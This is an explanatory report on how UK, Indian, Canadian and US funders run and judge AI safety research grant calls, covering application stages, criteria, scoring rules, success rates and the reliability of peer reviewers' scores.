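# How public and philanthropic funders select AI safety research proposals

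## The programmes and how a competitive call works

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether through faults in the system, misuse, or the way an organisation such as a bank or hospital has built the system into its work. The best-known branch is alignment research, which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* as research into building AI that follows human intent, avoids harmful side effects and remains under human oversight. Other branches include interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, and adversarial robustness, the study of how to make models withstand deliberate attack. In India's calls for proposals, AI safety research also includes deepfake detection and bias reduction.

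The companies that build the most advanced models do much of this research themselves, and they have the computing power and models that some of it needs. Funders pay for work elsewhere partly because a company tends to study what its own plans call for. OpenAI made a similar case in February 2026, when it gave $7.5 million to a research fund that AISI runs. According to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, the company argued that outside teams can explore ideas that fit no single organisation's roadmap, and that some money should go to research that would still matter if today's dominant methods stop working at larger scale. Government funders also look for work that companies are not already doing. DARPA (2026), the US military's research agency, wants research on national security problems that complements companies' work, and hopes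 to lower the technical risk enough that companies will then invest in the same directions. UK AISI's *Grants* says that the agency's Challenge Fund explicitly seeks research that would not happen without the grant, a property known as additionality. Foundations fund research in this area too. Oregon State University's *2026 Science of Trustworthy AI Grant* advertises a call by the foundation Schmidt Sciences for research on understanding, predicting and controlling risks from the most advanced systems.

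### The steps of a call

Funders award much of this money through competitive calls, in which a funder announces what it wants to pay for, takes applications and funds the ones it judges best. The Alignment Project, UK AISI's largest grant programme, followed this usual order in its first round, and AISI describes each step in *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*.

The call opened on 30 July 2025. AISI published its research priorities, eligibility rules, criteria for judging proposals and a timetable. Applicants could attend a webinar on 11 August and send in questions until 13 August. AISI answered relevant questions in a public document instead of replying to individual emails, so that every applicant could read the same answers.

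Applicants then had to pass an eligibility check. They confirmed that their organisation was a university, non-profit or company, that the person applying had the authority to do so, and that they would provide whatever AISI needed for due diligence, meaning background checks on the funding recipient. Once they passed, they could fill in the expression of interest (EOI), a short first application with up to 500 words on the problem and how to solve it, 500 on deliverables and timeline, and 200 on the budget, plus a list of up to five earlier pieces of work.

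AISI then screened the EOIs and judged the eligible ones against its published criteria. The timetable allowed one week for this, from the 10 September deadline to the results on 17 September, which looks very short for what turned out to be more than 800 applications. Shortlisted applicants had four weeks to write a full proposal and a detailed budget, with help from a Research Sponsor, an expert AISI assigned to each applicant. A panel independent of the Research Sponsors assessed the finished proposals, and each funder in the project's coalition could also score them by its own criteria.

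AISI planned to tell applicants the outcome between 5 and 19 November. The UK government announced the awards publicly on 20 February 2026, in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, though the winners may have known well before.

Before receiving any money, the grantee signs a funding agreement, whose terms are standard and not negotiable according to UK AISI's *How to apply*. (The deadline for signing is one week according to that page, but two weeks according to the guidance document.) AISI then pays monthly in arrears, against reports on agreed milestones, so the grantee normally has to spend its own money first. In exceptional cases, AISI may make one advance payment. When the project ends, the grantee submits a final report, and the Alignment Project team checks it against the outcomes in the agreement.

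Other calls rearrange these steps. The Challenge Fund's timetable began the day an application arrived, with two to four weeks for the EOI, about two weeks with a sponsor, and up to four more for the decision. India's Ministry of Electronics and IT invited EOIs for its second call on 10 December 2024 and announced the winners on 7 October 2025. Its announcement mentions a committee's evaluation but no second application. The US programme AI Forge includes a live presentation. Universities submit a five-page abstract, and a governing council invites some of them to a Pitch Day. After the council makes its final choice, a nonprofit, Riverside Research, negotiates a subcontract with each winner. The winners have twelve months, and then demonstrate their results to the council.

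### The main programmes

The Alignment Project began in July 2025 with over £15 million from a coalition of governments, companies and foundations. It funds research on alignment and on control (preventing an AI system from doing damage even if it tries to). Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million. By February 2026 it had made its first 60 awards, in eight countries, and gained new backers, including OpenAI and Microsoft.

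UK AISI's pages give two accounts of the £27 million associated with its Alignment Project. The February announcements give it as the total available through the fund, and the project site's home page likewise describes a global fund of over £27 million. But *The Alignment Project*, an overview on the same site, says that over £27 million is going out in the first round alone. The average grant doesn't show which account is right, since £27 million across 60 projects is £450,000 each, well inside the permitted range. Both would be true if AISI had committed the whole fund in one round. Later events are consistent with that but don't prove it. In February AISI expected to open another round in the summer, but by August the overview said that applications were closed and a similar programme was unlikely in 2026. It is still safer to follow the dated announcements and treat £27 million as the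 size of the fund.

AISI's first grant scheme was the Systemic Safety Grants, announced at the Seoul AI summit in 2024. It aims to make the systems in which people use AI, such as financial markets, healthcare and transport, better able to withstand AI failures. UK AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience* reports 20 seed grants of up to £200,000, so the awards total at most £4 million. The Challenge Fund followed in March 2025 with £5 million, according to the UK government, for grants of £50,000 to £200,000 on open questions in AI security, such as misuse and the protection of critical systems.

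The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a separate UK public funder, has a larger budget of £59 million for its Safeguarded AI programme. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, the programme aims to use fleets of AI agents to model critical systems and verify them mathematically. In September 2026 ARIA was still taking applications on a rolling basis for the programme's cybersecurity track.

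Official documents from 2025 on these programmes name the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which the government has since abolished. On 22 July 2026 the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) announced that other departments would take over DSIT's functions. The business department became the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (DBIST). Verdict's *The fall of DSIT* lists research funding among its new duties, which is why UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public research funder, uses the new department's name. Responsibility for AISI was to go to the Cabinet Office, so AISI's and UKRI's grants now belong under different departments.

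In India, the IndiaAI Mission, a body under the Ministry of Electronics and IT, runs Safe and Trusted AI calls for home-grown tools and guidelines for trustworthy AI. News On AIR's *IndiaAI Mission Selects Eight Responsible AI Projects Under Safe and Trusted AI* (2024) gives the first call's themes, which included machine unlearning (making a trained model forget particular data) and algorithm auditing. NDTV named the winning institutions, most of them public technical institutes. The Press Information Bureau's *IndiaAI Scales Up Safe AI Efforts with Cutting-Edge Solutions for Deepfake Detection* (2025) lists the second call's five projects: three on detecting deepfakes, one on gender bias in language models for agriculture, and one on security testing of generative AI. Neither round's announcement gives grant sizes.

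Canada runs its programme through CIFAR, a research institute in Toronto that manages the research arm of the Canadian AI Safety Institute. The programme funds Canadian work directly and also contributed up to $1 million to the Alignment Project for research in Canada (Davidson, 2025, *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative*). In March 2026 CIFAR announced awards of over $1 million for work on the social and technical sides of AI safety together.

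The closest US federal counterpart is AI Forge, which DARPA and the National Science Foundation (NSF) set up for university research on interpretability, control and robustness. DARPA's *AI Forge* reports nearly 130 responses to its first request for information. An early post, *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, put projects at $750,000 to $3 million or more, but the first cycle capped budgets at $1.5 million. New calls should come about every six months, but none appeared to be open at the end of November 2026. The programme's home page, run by the contractor GovSignals, listed research challenges for a second cycle but no deadline, and still gave 23 October as the date a schedule would appear.

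Researchers can also apply to NSF's general calls. NSF released twelve of them on 17 August 2026, covering computer science, biology, engineering and other fields (MeriTalk, *NSF Opens $1.5B Foundational-Research Portfolio*). None is specific to AI safety. An NSF spokesperson told FedScoop that the calls are subject to annual appropriations, so the money depends on Congress (*NSF offers $1.5 billion in foundational research funding*).

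### Success rates

A call's success rate is the number of awards divided by the number of applications. Four calls have published both numbers.

| Call | Applications | Awards | Success rate | Grant size | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project, round 1 | 800+ | 60 | about 7.5% | £50,000 to £1 million | UK AISI |
| Systemic Safety Grants | 300+ | 20 | about 7% | up to £200,000 | UK AISI |
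| India, Safe and Trusted AI, first call | 2,000+ | 8 | 0.4% | not announced | NDTV |
| India, Safe and Trusted AI, second call | 400+ | 5 | about 1.25% | not announced | Press Information Bureau |

Every application count is a round number with "more than" in front of it, so the true rates are slightly lower than these.

The rates in the table depend partly on how each funder takes and counts applications, so they don't reliably show which funders are more demanding. A short form attracts people with half-developed ideas, and the Alignment Project asked for no more than 1,200 words of argument at the first stage. AISI invited 101 full proposals and funded 60, so counting only full proposals would give a very different rate of 59%.

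Eligibility rules affect the number of applications too. The Alignment Project accepted applications from anywhere in the world and received them from 42 countries. For the Systemic Safety Grants, the lead applicant had to be in the UK, according to Research Connect's *First Call of Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants to Open Soon*, although teams could include collaborators abroad. Grant size also matters, because £1 million will attract research groups that wouldn't spend time applying for £200,000.

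The number of awards may also depend little on the quality of the proposals. Before the Systemic Safety call opened, UK AISI's *Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants* said to expect around 20 grants, and AISI made 20. If 600 people had applied, the success rate would probably have been half as high, with no change in the standard of review. India's first call had eight themes and eight winners, which suggests that the ministry planned to fund one project per theme, though it did not say so. If so, the 0.4% success rate mostly reflects how many people applied.

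### Transparency and fairness

A low success rate is acceptable to rejected applicants, and to the public that pays, only if the selection is transparent and fair. A call is transparent if outsiders can see its rules, its results and the reasons for its decisions. It is fair if the funder treats similar proposals alike and excludes no group for reasons unrelated to merit. People can disagree about what counts as merit. For example, AI Forge admits only US universities and military academies, and a programme with a national security purpose can give a reason for this restriction that a general science fund could not.

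Transparency and fairness can exist separately, although some practices, such as AISI's public answers to applicants' questions, serve both. According to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, a university may submit one abstract per cycle, and if several arrive, the programme evaluates only the first that meets the formal requirements. This rule is public, but if two teams at a large university apply without knowing of each other and the weaker applies first, the stronger abstract is excluded for a reason unrelated to its merit. University administrators must sign a letter endorsing each application and could hold their own contest first, but the published rules do not cover that part of the selection. If the programme instead dropped the limit and had the same reviewers read every abstract by the same standard, but published neither the standard nor the results, both teams would get a fair hearing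 but outsiders could not verify it.

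## How criteria and first screening produce a shortlist

AISI and India's Ministry of Electronics and IT both publish their criteria for judging proposals but not the weight given to each, although the weights alone can decide which proposal wins.

### The UK and Indian criteria

UK AISI set five criteria for the Alignment Project. A proposal is relevant if it fits the programme's objectives, ideally by addressing one of the listed research priorities, and clearly defines the problem. It is feasible if the team could carry out the plan with the time and money requested. It is innovative if it goes beyond small improvements to existing work, and actionable if it has tangible outputs and a way to get them to people who could use them, such as regulators or companies. The fifth criterion, capacity, covers the team's expertise, its track record and whether its budget is reasonable.

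Four of the five criteria came from AISI's first grant scheme. *Systemic AI Safety Grants* (2024), a list of answers to applicants that AISI published under its former name, the AI Safety Institute, describes successful proposals as "innovative, relevant, feasible, and actionable". The fifth criterion, capacity, makes things harder for newcomers. AISI invited applications from people who were only beginning to explore alignment. But when asked whether career changers could apply, it replied in the call's public answers, *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (AI Security Institute, 2025), that approval was less likely without evidence of having delivered work in the field. Established researchers from other disciplines were presumably at less of a disadvantage, since the winning projects include work in mathematics, economics and cognitive science.

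IndiaAI's *Call for Expression of Interest on Stress Testing Tool*, from October 2025, sets eight criteria. The call came after the two rounds whose results are known, so its criteria don't explain who won those rounds. IndiaAI wanted tools for testing how AI systems behave under strain, such as a cyber-attack or a surge in traffic, and offered up to ₹1 crore (10 million rupees) per project for one year.

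| Criterion | What IndiaAI asks |
|---|---|
| Alignment with objectives | Does the project promote safe and trusted AI and address a stated problem? |
| Innovation and impact | Is the approach new, and is its contribution likely to be significant? |
| Technical evaluation | Are the method and plan robust, and does the model's design suit its use? |
| Data relevance | Do the datasets reflect the region and living conditions of the intended users? |
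| Collaborative approach | Do the partners come from different sectors, and have they worked together before? |
| Feasibility and resources | Are the timeline and budget realistic? |
| Monitoring and evaluation | Are there measurable milestones and outcomes? |
| Scalability and market adoption | Is there a partnership to show that the tool works at scale, and a practical plan for adoption? |

The first Indian round, MeitY's *Call for Expression of Interest on Responsible AI*, ran from December 2023 to February 2024 and had only five criteria. Technical evaluation, data relevance, and scalability and market adoption were added later, and they favour tools that people in India could soon use. IndiaAI also ruled out academic concept notes without a deployable set of tools. AISI had no preference between theoretical and empirical work, so some of the mathematics it funded would probably have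 been out of scope in India.

In its first call, India's MeitY listed ten themes and offered support for ten projects, but the announcement of the winners gave only eight themes. MeitY may therefore have planned one project per theme and left two themes unfilled. It's unclear why, because with more than 2,000 proposals it would be surprising if none on those two themes had been good enough.

None of these documents gives weights or pass marks. The Indian ones also leave unclear how much the applicant's institution matters. IndiaAI wrote that the evaluation would focus on institutions' capability, track record and capacity in AI, but none of its eight criteria covers these directly. A small company with an excellent plan therefore can't tell from the call whether it has a real chance.

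### Passing every criterion or adding up scores

According to the AI Security Institute, an application to the Alignment Project must pass all five criteria to succeed. Under this rule, the funder rejects a proposal with one serious weakness, however good the rest is. The common alternative is a weighted sum, in which the funder multiplies each criterion's score by its weight and adds the results, with the weights totaling 100%. This lets strength on one criterion make up for weakness on another.

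Suppose a funder can fund only one of three proposals, and reviewers score each criterion from 1 to 5. Proposal A is a sound but modest study by a competent team. Proposal B is a new mathematical approach with an unrealistic timetable. Proposal C is an excellent team's plan to repeat an existing experiment on more models.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Feasibility | 3 | 2 | 5 |
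| Innovation | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Actionability | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Capacity | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| At least 3 on every criterion? | yes | no | no |
| Weighted sum, 20% each | 3.4 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| Weighted sum, innovation 40%, others 15% | 3.3 | 4.25 | 3.65 |

The same reviewer scores produce a different winner under each rule. Proposal A wins under the pass-all rule, although it has the lowest total with either set of weights. Proposal C wins if the criteria are weighted equally, and B wins if innovation counts for 40%.

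The pass-all result also depends on where the funder sets the pass mark. If the mark is 2, all three proposals pass and the funder needs another way to choose between them. If it is 4, none of them passes.

The better rule depends on the criterion. Pass marks make sense for feasibility and relevance, because a project that can't be carried out produces nothing, however original it is, and an irrelevant one is no use to the programme. Innovation is more a matter of degree, and a careful repeat of an important experiment may well deserve money. A funder could set those two pass marks and use a weighted sum for the rest of the decision. In the example, B then drops out and C wins on either set of weights.

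Pass-all rules also magnify reviewers' mistakes. If reviewers wrongly fail a good proposal on each criterion 10% of the time, and their mistakes on different criteria are independent, a proposal that deserves to pass all five criteria will do so 59% of the time (0.9⁵). With eight criteria, it will pass 43% of the time. Real mistakes probably cluster, because a reviewer who dislikes a proposal tends to mark it down on every criterion, so the true loss should be smaller.

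When criteria overlap, a weighted sum counts the same strength twice. IndiaAI asks about partnerships under its collaborative approach criterion and again under scalability and market adoption. An applicant with well-known partners would gain on both, even with equal weights.

AISI may not have applied a strict pass-all rule at the first stage. When asked at the webinar which of the five criteria tended to be the most decisive for shortlisting EOIs, AISI said that it evaluated EOIs "holistically", and that the most likely to succeed clearly showed relevance, feasibility and practical impact while being technically sound and novel. A holistic judgement normally lets strengths offset weaknesses, which a pass-all rule does not allow. Perhaps reviewers judged EOIs as a whole, and the panel later required a pass on every criterion. Or perhaps the pass marks were low, and reviewers chose holistically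 among the many EOIs that cleared them.

The difference matters most for an applicant like B. A Research Sponsor could help fix an unrealistic timetable in a few weeks, but only if the EOI passes the first screening.

### The Alignment Project's screening

AISI first verified each organisation's legal registration, looked at its finances and ran it through Spotlight, a government tool for vetting grant applicants. It rejected applicants that showed signs of fraud or financial instability, or that failed the eligibility rules. One common mistake was naming a PhD student without an employment contract as the lead applicant. If a shortlisted EOI did this, AISI would ask the team to put forward someone else rather than reject the application.

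The EOI itself came next, with two 500-word statements and a 200-word budget note. UK AISI's guidance breaks the five criteria into 16 points, which leaves an average of 75 words for each. Reviewers could judge the team partly from its list of earlier work, but the first statement alone had to cover the problem, its importance, the solution and what was new about it. Applicants who write well in few words probably had an advantage, as did those whose idea the reviewers already knew.

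The Research Sponsors reviewed the EOIs themselves. According to the AI Security Institute, they had no quota and shortlisted EOIs by how likely the project was to win funding eventually. At this first stage, they were therefore partly predicting what the independent panel would decide about a longer document.

The one-week timetable is plausible with enough readers. At 15 minutes each, reading 800 EOIs once takes 200 hours, which five people could manage in five working days. Reading each one twice in that time would take ten people. The guidance doesn't give the number of Sponsors, so the actual time per EOI may have been longer or shorter. In *Safety Research Grants*, the AI company Thinking Machines asks for a one-page summary and likewise promises to review proposals within a week of the deadline.

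AISI invited 101 applicants to continue, about one in eight. Each then worked with a Sponsor on an updated EOI, a project plan and a detailed budget. The guidance allowed four weeks for this, although the public answers say it typically takes three. The Sponsor could advise on scope, methods, risks and costs, and made a final check before the applicant submitted. AISI also mentions help with the project's theory of change, the steps by which the research is supposed to make AI safer.

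The public announcement on 20 February 2026 came three months after the last planned date for decisions, 19 November, and 18 weeks after the deadline for full proposals. This doesn't show that the assessment ran late, because AISI may have told the winners in November and saved the news for the AI Impact Summit in India. Ministers made the announcement as the summit was closing, according to a government release reposted by the grants website Granted AI.

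The budget also grew from £15 million to £27 million. If the 60 awards used all of it, the original budget would have paid for about 33 awards of the same average size. Some winners may therefore have been funded only because money was added after they applied.

### The Systemic Safety route

AISI had people outside government do the first screening for the Systemic Safety Grants. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) ran the review and recruited reviewers through an open survey, *Systemic AI Safety Grants Programme* (2024), aimed at researchers, businesses and charities. UKRI asked each volunteer for about three hours between 28 November and 5 December 2024. More than 150 reviewers reduced over 300 applications to 82, which an expert panel then assessed.

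If each reviewer spent three hours, together they spent at least 450 hours, or about an hour and a half per application. The Alignment Project's Sponsors would have needed about 1,200 hours to spend as long on each of 800 expressions of interest.

| | Applications | Shortlisted | Awards | Share shortlisted | Share of shortlist funded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project, round 1 | 800+ | 101 | 60 | about 13% | 59% |
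| Systemic Safety Grants | 300+ | 82 | 20 | about 27% | 24% |

The Alignment Project did most of its selection at the first stage, based on 1,200 words, and applicants who passed had a better than even chance of funding. In the Systemic Safety Grants, the two stages rejected similar proportions of applicants. The Alignment Project's approach saves applicants work, because few people write a full proposal that is then rejected. But it makes the largest cut when reviewers know least about each project, and applicants who explain a good idea badly get no second chance.

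The AI Safety Institute's *Systemic Safety Grants* (2024) notice barred applicants from changing their proposals after submission. Shortlisted applicants had to add a detailed budget, information about partners and whatever the background checks required by 9 January 2025, but the panel otherwise judged the same text as the first reviewers. As a result, the time from the deadline to the planned decision was shorter, at about seven weeks compared with ten for the Alignment Project. The institute also kept the option of using partial randomisation, or drawing lots, to choose the shortlist.

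The Challenge Fund couldn't compare all its applications at once because they arrived over several months. The AI Security Institute's (AISI) *New updates to the AISI Challenge Fund* reports over a hundred in the first three months. When expressions of interest come in one at a time, the funder has to judge each against a fixed standard, without knowing whether something better will arrive next month. This also lets the funder answer sooner, though AISI was slow to do so. Its early notice, *AISI Challenge Fund* (2025), allowed up to 12 weeks for shortlisting and another 12 for the decision after the full application. AISI later cut shortlisting to between two and four weeks and the final decision to four weeks.

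### Would the research happen anyway?

The Challenge Fund asks for additionality, and the Alignment Project asked for something similar. According to the AI Security Institute, applicants had to justify in the budget note why their organisation needed the project's money to do the research. But additionality isn't one of the five criteria, so it is unclear what happened to applicants who gave a poor answer.

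Additionality can reverse a ranking by quality. Suppose a famous group's project would be worth 10 on some scale and has an 80% chance of being funded elsewhere. A grant then adds 2 on average, because the work would have gone ahead anyway 80% of the time. A little-known group's project would be worth 5 but has a 10% chance of other funding, so a grant adds 4.5. Reviewers who look only at quality would pick the famous group. Reviewers who give a lot of weight to track record would too, because the record that makes a team look reliable also helps it raise money from others.

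This calculation somewhat undervalues a grant to the famous group. If another foundation would have paid for the group's project, AISI's grant frees that foundation's money for something else, which may also be good safety research. The grant adds least to safety research when the freed money would be spent outside the field, for example if a company would have paid for the project from its general research budget.

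Nobody can observe what would have happened without the grant, and applicants have every reason to say the work would not have gone ahead. A funder can ask for facts that are harder to invent, such as which other funders have turned the project down and what the team would do with half the money. The Alignment Project required applicants to declare any co-funding. A 200-word note that also has to explain the budget leaves little space for more.

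### Could the research make AI more dangerous?

Some safety research also makes AI systems more capable. If it helps developers build powerful systems before anyone knows how to control them, it could do more harm than good.

None of the Alignment Project's five criteria covers this possibility, and neither do the criteria in the first Indian call or the stress-testing call. The official notices for the Challenge Fund and the Systemic Safety Grants don't mention it either. In its guidance, the Alignment Project tells applicants to consider "potential risks and mitigation strategies", but under feasibility, where the phrase most naturally means risks to the project's success. Individual reviewers may have considered capabilities without a prompt.

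For example, one of the three awards that UK AISI described in its announcement went to Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford. They want to make the training of AI models more predictable, so that developers can steer it towards safer results. They will also test whether a change to the attention blocks, a core component of today's language models, makes training converge faster and improves performance. If it does, a company could use the change to build stronger models sooner. The project may still be well worth funding, but AISI published no criterion for weighing its effect on safety against its effect on capabilities.

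AISI accepted projects that investigate new threats, and IndiaAI invited tools that probe for data leakage and model extraction (copying a model by studying its answers). Attackers can use such tools to find weaknesses just as defenders can, so it matters how grantees publish them. The Alignment Project left publication restrictions to case-by-case decisions. The AI Safety Institute's terms for the Systemic Safety Grants required grantees to make every reasonable effort to share their findings and release any software under an open-source licence, unless they agreed otherwise in writing with UKRI. A grantee with a dangerous result would therefore have had to ask for an exception, although openness is a sensible default for publicly funded research.

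Funders have some reason to leave out a criterion on whether the research could do harm. Much safety research has some use in building better models, reviewers would often misjudge how much, and a grant of a few hundred thousand pounds is tiny beside what the leading companies spend. A strict criterion could therefore exclude useful work for very little gain in safety. But funders could easily ask applicants for two or three sentences on how others might misuse the results and what the applicants would withhold. If the answers were scored as part of a weighted sum, high marks for innovation could outweigh a serious danger, and the most innovative proposals may well be the most dangerous. A pass mark that only a few alarming proposals would fail seems better.

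### Help for the shortlisted applicants

The 101 applicants on the Alignment Project's shortlist received expert help that was useful even if they weren't funded. The other 700 or so received neither expert help nor individual feedback.

There are good arguments for concentrating help in this way. AISI wanted researchers from fields with no history of alignment work, who are the most likely to have a strong method but a weak explanation of how it would make AI safer. A Sponsor who knows alignment research can fix that quickly. Sponsors can also correct a poor budget or an overambitious plan before any public money is committed.

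However, the help takes a lot of time. If each Sponsor spent four hours a week on an applicant for four weeks, the total would be about 1,600 hours, eight times what it takes to read every EOI once for 15 minutes. AISI could have spent part of that time on a second or third reading of the EOIs near the cut-off, where extra care is most likely to change the result and an error matters a lot to the applicant. The EOI in 101st place may be no better than the one in 102nd, but its author gets a month of advice and, on average, a 59% chance of an award.

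Coaching also makes the final proposals harder to judge. A panel reading a polished plan can't easily tell how much of it came from the Sponsor, who may be less involved once the project starts. Some Sponsors will coach better or give more time than others, and applicants have no control over which one AISI assigns.

AISI could fairly easily test whether coaching improves the choice of projects by asking the panel to score a sample of the original expressions of interest alongside the full proposals and checking how often the ranking changes. If the ranking rarely changes, Sponsors could give most of their advice after the award, and only to funded teams. In the meantime, AISI could send rejected applicants a short list of the most common reasons for rejection. These applicants were free to revise their ideas and apply again in a later round, although UK AISI has since called a similar programme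 unlikely in 2026.

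## How far reviewers' scores agree and what they predict

Reviewers who read the same proposal against the same criteria often give it very different scores. The Alignment Project's first round funded only 7.5% of proposals. At that rate, a funder that has three people review each proposal will probably reject more than half of those that a much larger panel would have chosen. Scores only weakly predict how well a project will turn out, and reviewers are better at rejecting poor proposals than at choosing among good ones. This evidence comes from other fields, mostly medicine, because no AI safety funder appears to have published such measurements.

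### Measuring agreement

Inter-rater reliability is the degree to which different reviewers give the same proposals similar scores, on a scale where 1 is full agreement. The usual measure is the intraclass correlation, the share of all variation in scores that comes from differences between proposals. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, define it for a single reviewer as

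r = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

where τ² is the variance between proposals and σ² is the variance among reviewers' scores for the same proposal. If r is 0.2, a fifth of the variation comes from the proposals. The spread of opinion about one proposal, measured as a standard deviation, is then twice the spread in quality between proposals.

Averaging several reviewers' scores cancels out part of their disagreement. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k reviewers:

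reliability of k reviewers = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The UK Metascience Unit, which runs experiments on how the UK funds research, reported in *A year in metascience (2025)* that reliability rose from 0.4 with three reviewers to 0.7 with nine. The data came from a trial of distributed peer review, in which applicants to a call review one another's proposals. The call was apparently for early-career fellowships on how AI is changing science. Under UKRI's (2025) rules for those fellowships, each applicant scored about eight proposals from 1 to 6, and the average score decided the ranking. UKRI did not match reviewers to proposals by expertise.

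Both of the Unit's figures fit a single-reviewer reliability of about 0.18. With that value, the formula gives 0.40 for three reviewers and 0.66 for nine, which rounds to 0.7. The improvement is therefore about what averaging more scores would produce, even if individual reviewers were no more reliable.

A value of 0.18 is low but not unusual. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) covers four Norwegian funders, and *Heterogeneity of Inter-Rater Reliabilities of Grant Peer Reviews and Its Determinants* (Mutz, Bornmann and Daniel, 2012) covers the Austrian Science Fund. Erosheva and colleagues analysed scores from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, and from the American Institute of Biological Sciences (AIBS), which runs reviews for other funders. They also collected earlier results, including those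 for NSF.

| Funder or reviewing body | Proposals | One reviewer | Average of three | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Norwegian funders | 24,690 | 0.18 to 0.29 | 0.40 to 0.55 | Hesselberg and colleagues |
| Austrian Science Fund | 8,329 | 0.26 | 0.51 | Mutz and colleagues; Erosheva and colleagues |
| NSF | 150 | 0.18 to 0.37 | 0.40 to 0.64 | Erosheva and colleagues |
| NIH | 2,076 | 0.34 | 0.61 | Erosheva and colleagues |
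| AIBS | 72 | 0.37 | 0.64 | Erosheva and colleagues |

The three-reviewer values for Norway, Austria and NSF are calculated from the formula. Researchers disagree about which values count as good. Erosheva and colleagues, using a common set of cut-offs, call 0.61 good. Hesselberg and colleagues use the word only for values of at least 0.75, and reaching that level would take between 8 and 14 reviewers per application at the Norwegian funders.

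Reviewers can also agree closely and still have low reliability when proposals receive similar scores, because small disagreements are then enough to change their order. At one of the Norwegian funders, the Foundation Dam, individual scores were on average only 0.54 points from the application's mean on a seven-point scale, the smallest gap of the four. But its reliability was also the lowest, at 0.18, because nearly all its applications received similar scores. The same effect may explain a result that seems to contradict the table. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* (Pina, Hren and Marušić, 2015) found very high agreement among reviewers of a European Union fellowship scheme, and suggested that strong proposals and generally high scores were part of the reason.

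### The effect on who wins

The harm from low reliability depends on how few proposals a funder can support. The example below uses a call with 800 applications and 60 awards, roughly the size of the Alignment Project's first round. It assumes that scores and quality are normally distributed. "Quality" here means only the average score that a very large panel of similar reviewers would give, so it includes any prejudice they all share. On these assumptions, the correlation between a proposal's average score and its quality is the square root of the reliability.

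| | Three reviewers each | Nine reviewers each |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Share of the true top 7.5% that wins funding | 38% | 58% |
| Number of the 60 best proposals that win | 23 | 35 |
| Reviews needed | 2,400 | 7,200 |

With three reviewers, 37 of the 60 best proposals lose to weaker ones. Tripling the number of reviews rescues only 12 of them.

The funder still does much better than chance, because most of the proposals that win by mistake fell just short of the top 60. Perfect scoring would raise the average quality of the winners above that of a random draw. Three reviewers achieve 63% of that gain, and nine achieve 84%. Scoring errors therefore harm individual applicants more than the programme. An applicant with one of the 60 best proposals has a worse than even chance of winning, and can learn little about the proposal from a rejection.

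A higher success rate would help as much as more reviewers. If the same call could fund half of its applications, 72% of the deserving ones would win with only three reviewers per application. India's first Safe and Trusted AI call made 8 awards from more than 2,000 applications. Nobody has published the reliability of its scores, but if it was 0.4, only about 16% of the best eight applications, or one or two, would have won.

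### The workload

It is hard to get nine reviews for each proposal. If one review takes two hours, 7,200 reviews take 14,400 hours, more than eight years of full-time work for one person. Coe notes in *Metascience comes of age* that the Metascience Unit itself recognised how hard it is to find nine reviewers when funders already struggle to recruit them. The volunteers who screened the Systemic Safety Grants had about an hour and a half in total for each application, enough for three reviews of about half an hour each.

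Funders can get more reviews if applicants review each other's proposals. UKRI's *Transformative Sustainable AI Technologies Distributed Peer Review* (2026) requires each team applying to the call to review six to ten proposals within four weeks. It suggests up to 1,500 words per review, so this is a burden for a small team.

A funder could save reviews by getting three for each of the 800 proposals, then six more for the 200 that score highest. That takes 3,600 reviews, half as many as nine for every proposal. On the assumptions above, those 200 would include about 87% of the proposals that would be funded if all 800 got nine reviews. Proposals far below the funding line lose very little, since more reviews would rarely get them funded.

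### Why reviewers disagree

Some reviewers are harsher than others, but this accounts for little of the disagreement. Hesselberg and colleagues used 89,284 of 134,991 reviews in their main analysis. Adjusting every score for how strict or lenient that reviewer usually was reduced disagreement by only about 1.5%. Most of the disagreement came from how a particular reviewer read a particular application.

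In one study, reviews by outside experts showed about 15% more disagreement, measured by how far scores were from an application's mean, contrary to the hypothesis that specialists would agree more than general panel members. In-depth reviews showed about 6% less. The funders didn't assign reviewers at random and may have sent the most difficult applications to outside experts, so the study doesn't prove that expertise causes disagreement. But it suggests that funders shouldn't expect specialist reviewers alone to resolve disagreement.

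Training reviewers may not solve it either. Hesselberg and colleagues cite a recent review that found only ten controlled trials of reviewer training, across grants and journals, and no clear evidence that any method works. They recommend clearer criteria and more structured forms, but expect small gains.

Hamilton (2018), in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, describes an experiment, published in 2018, in which Elizabeth Pier and colleagues compared NIH reviewers' written comments with their scores. Each reviewer consistently gave worse scores to proposals in which they listed more weaknesses, but reviewers differed in how many points they took off for a given number of weaknesses. Two reviewers could therefore find the same faults and give different scores, a problem that a clearer review form could fix.

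UK AISI and India's ministry publish criteria without weights, which leaves the same room for disagreement unless they give reviewers more guidance in private. If one reviewer sees an unrealistic timetable as a minor flaw and another sees it as fatal, their scores will differ even though they agree that the timetable is unrealistic. A scoring guide with worked examples would be easy to try.

### Agreement among the best proposals

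Pier's experiment is better known for its main finding, that the reviewers did not agree at all. In a close imitation of NIH's process, 43 experienced NIH reviewers scored 25 real applications, some of which NIH had funded on the first attempt and the others after revision. From 83 ratings, Pier's team estimated a single-reviewer reliability of 0 (95% confidence interval 0 to 0.14).

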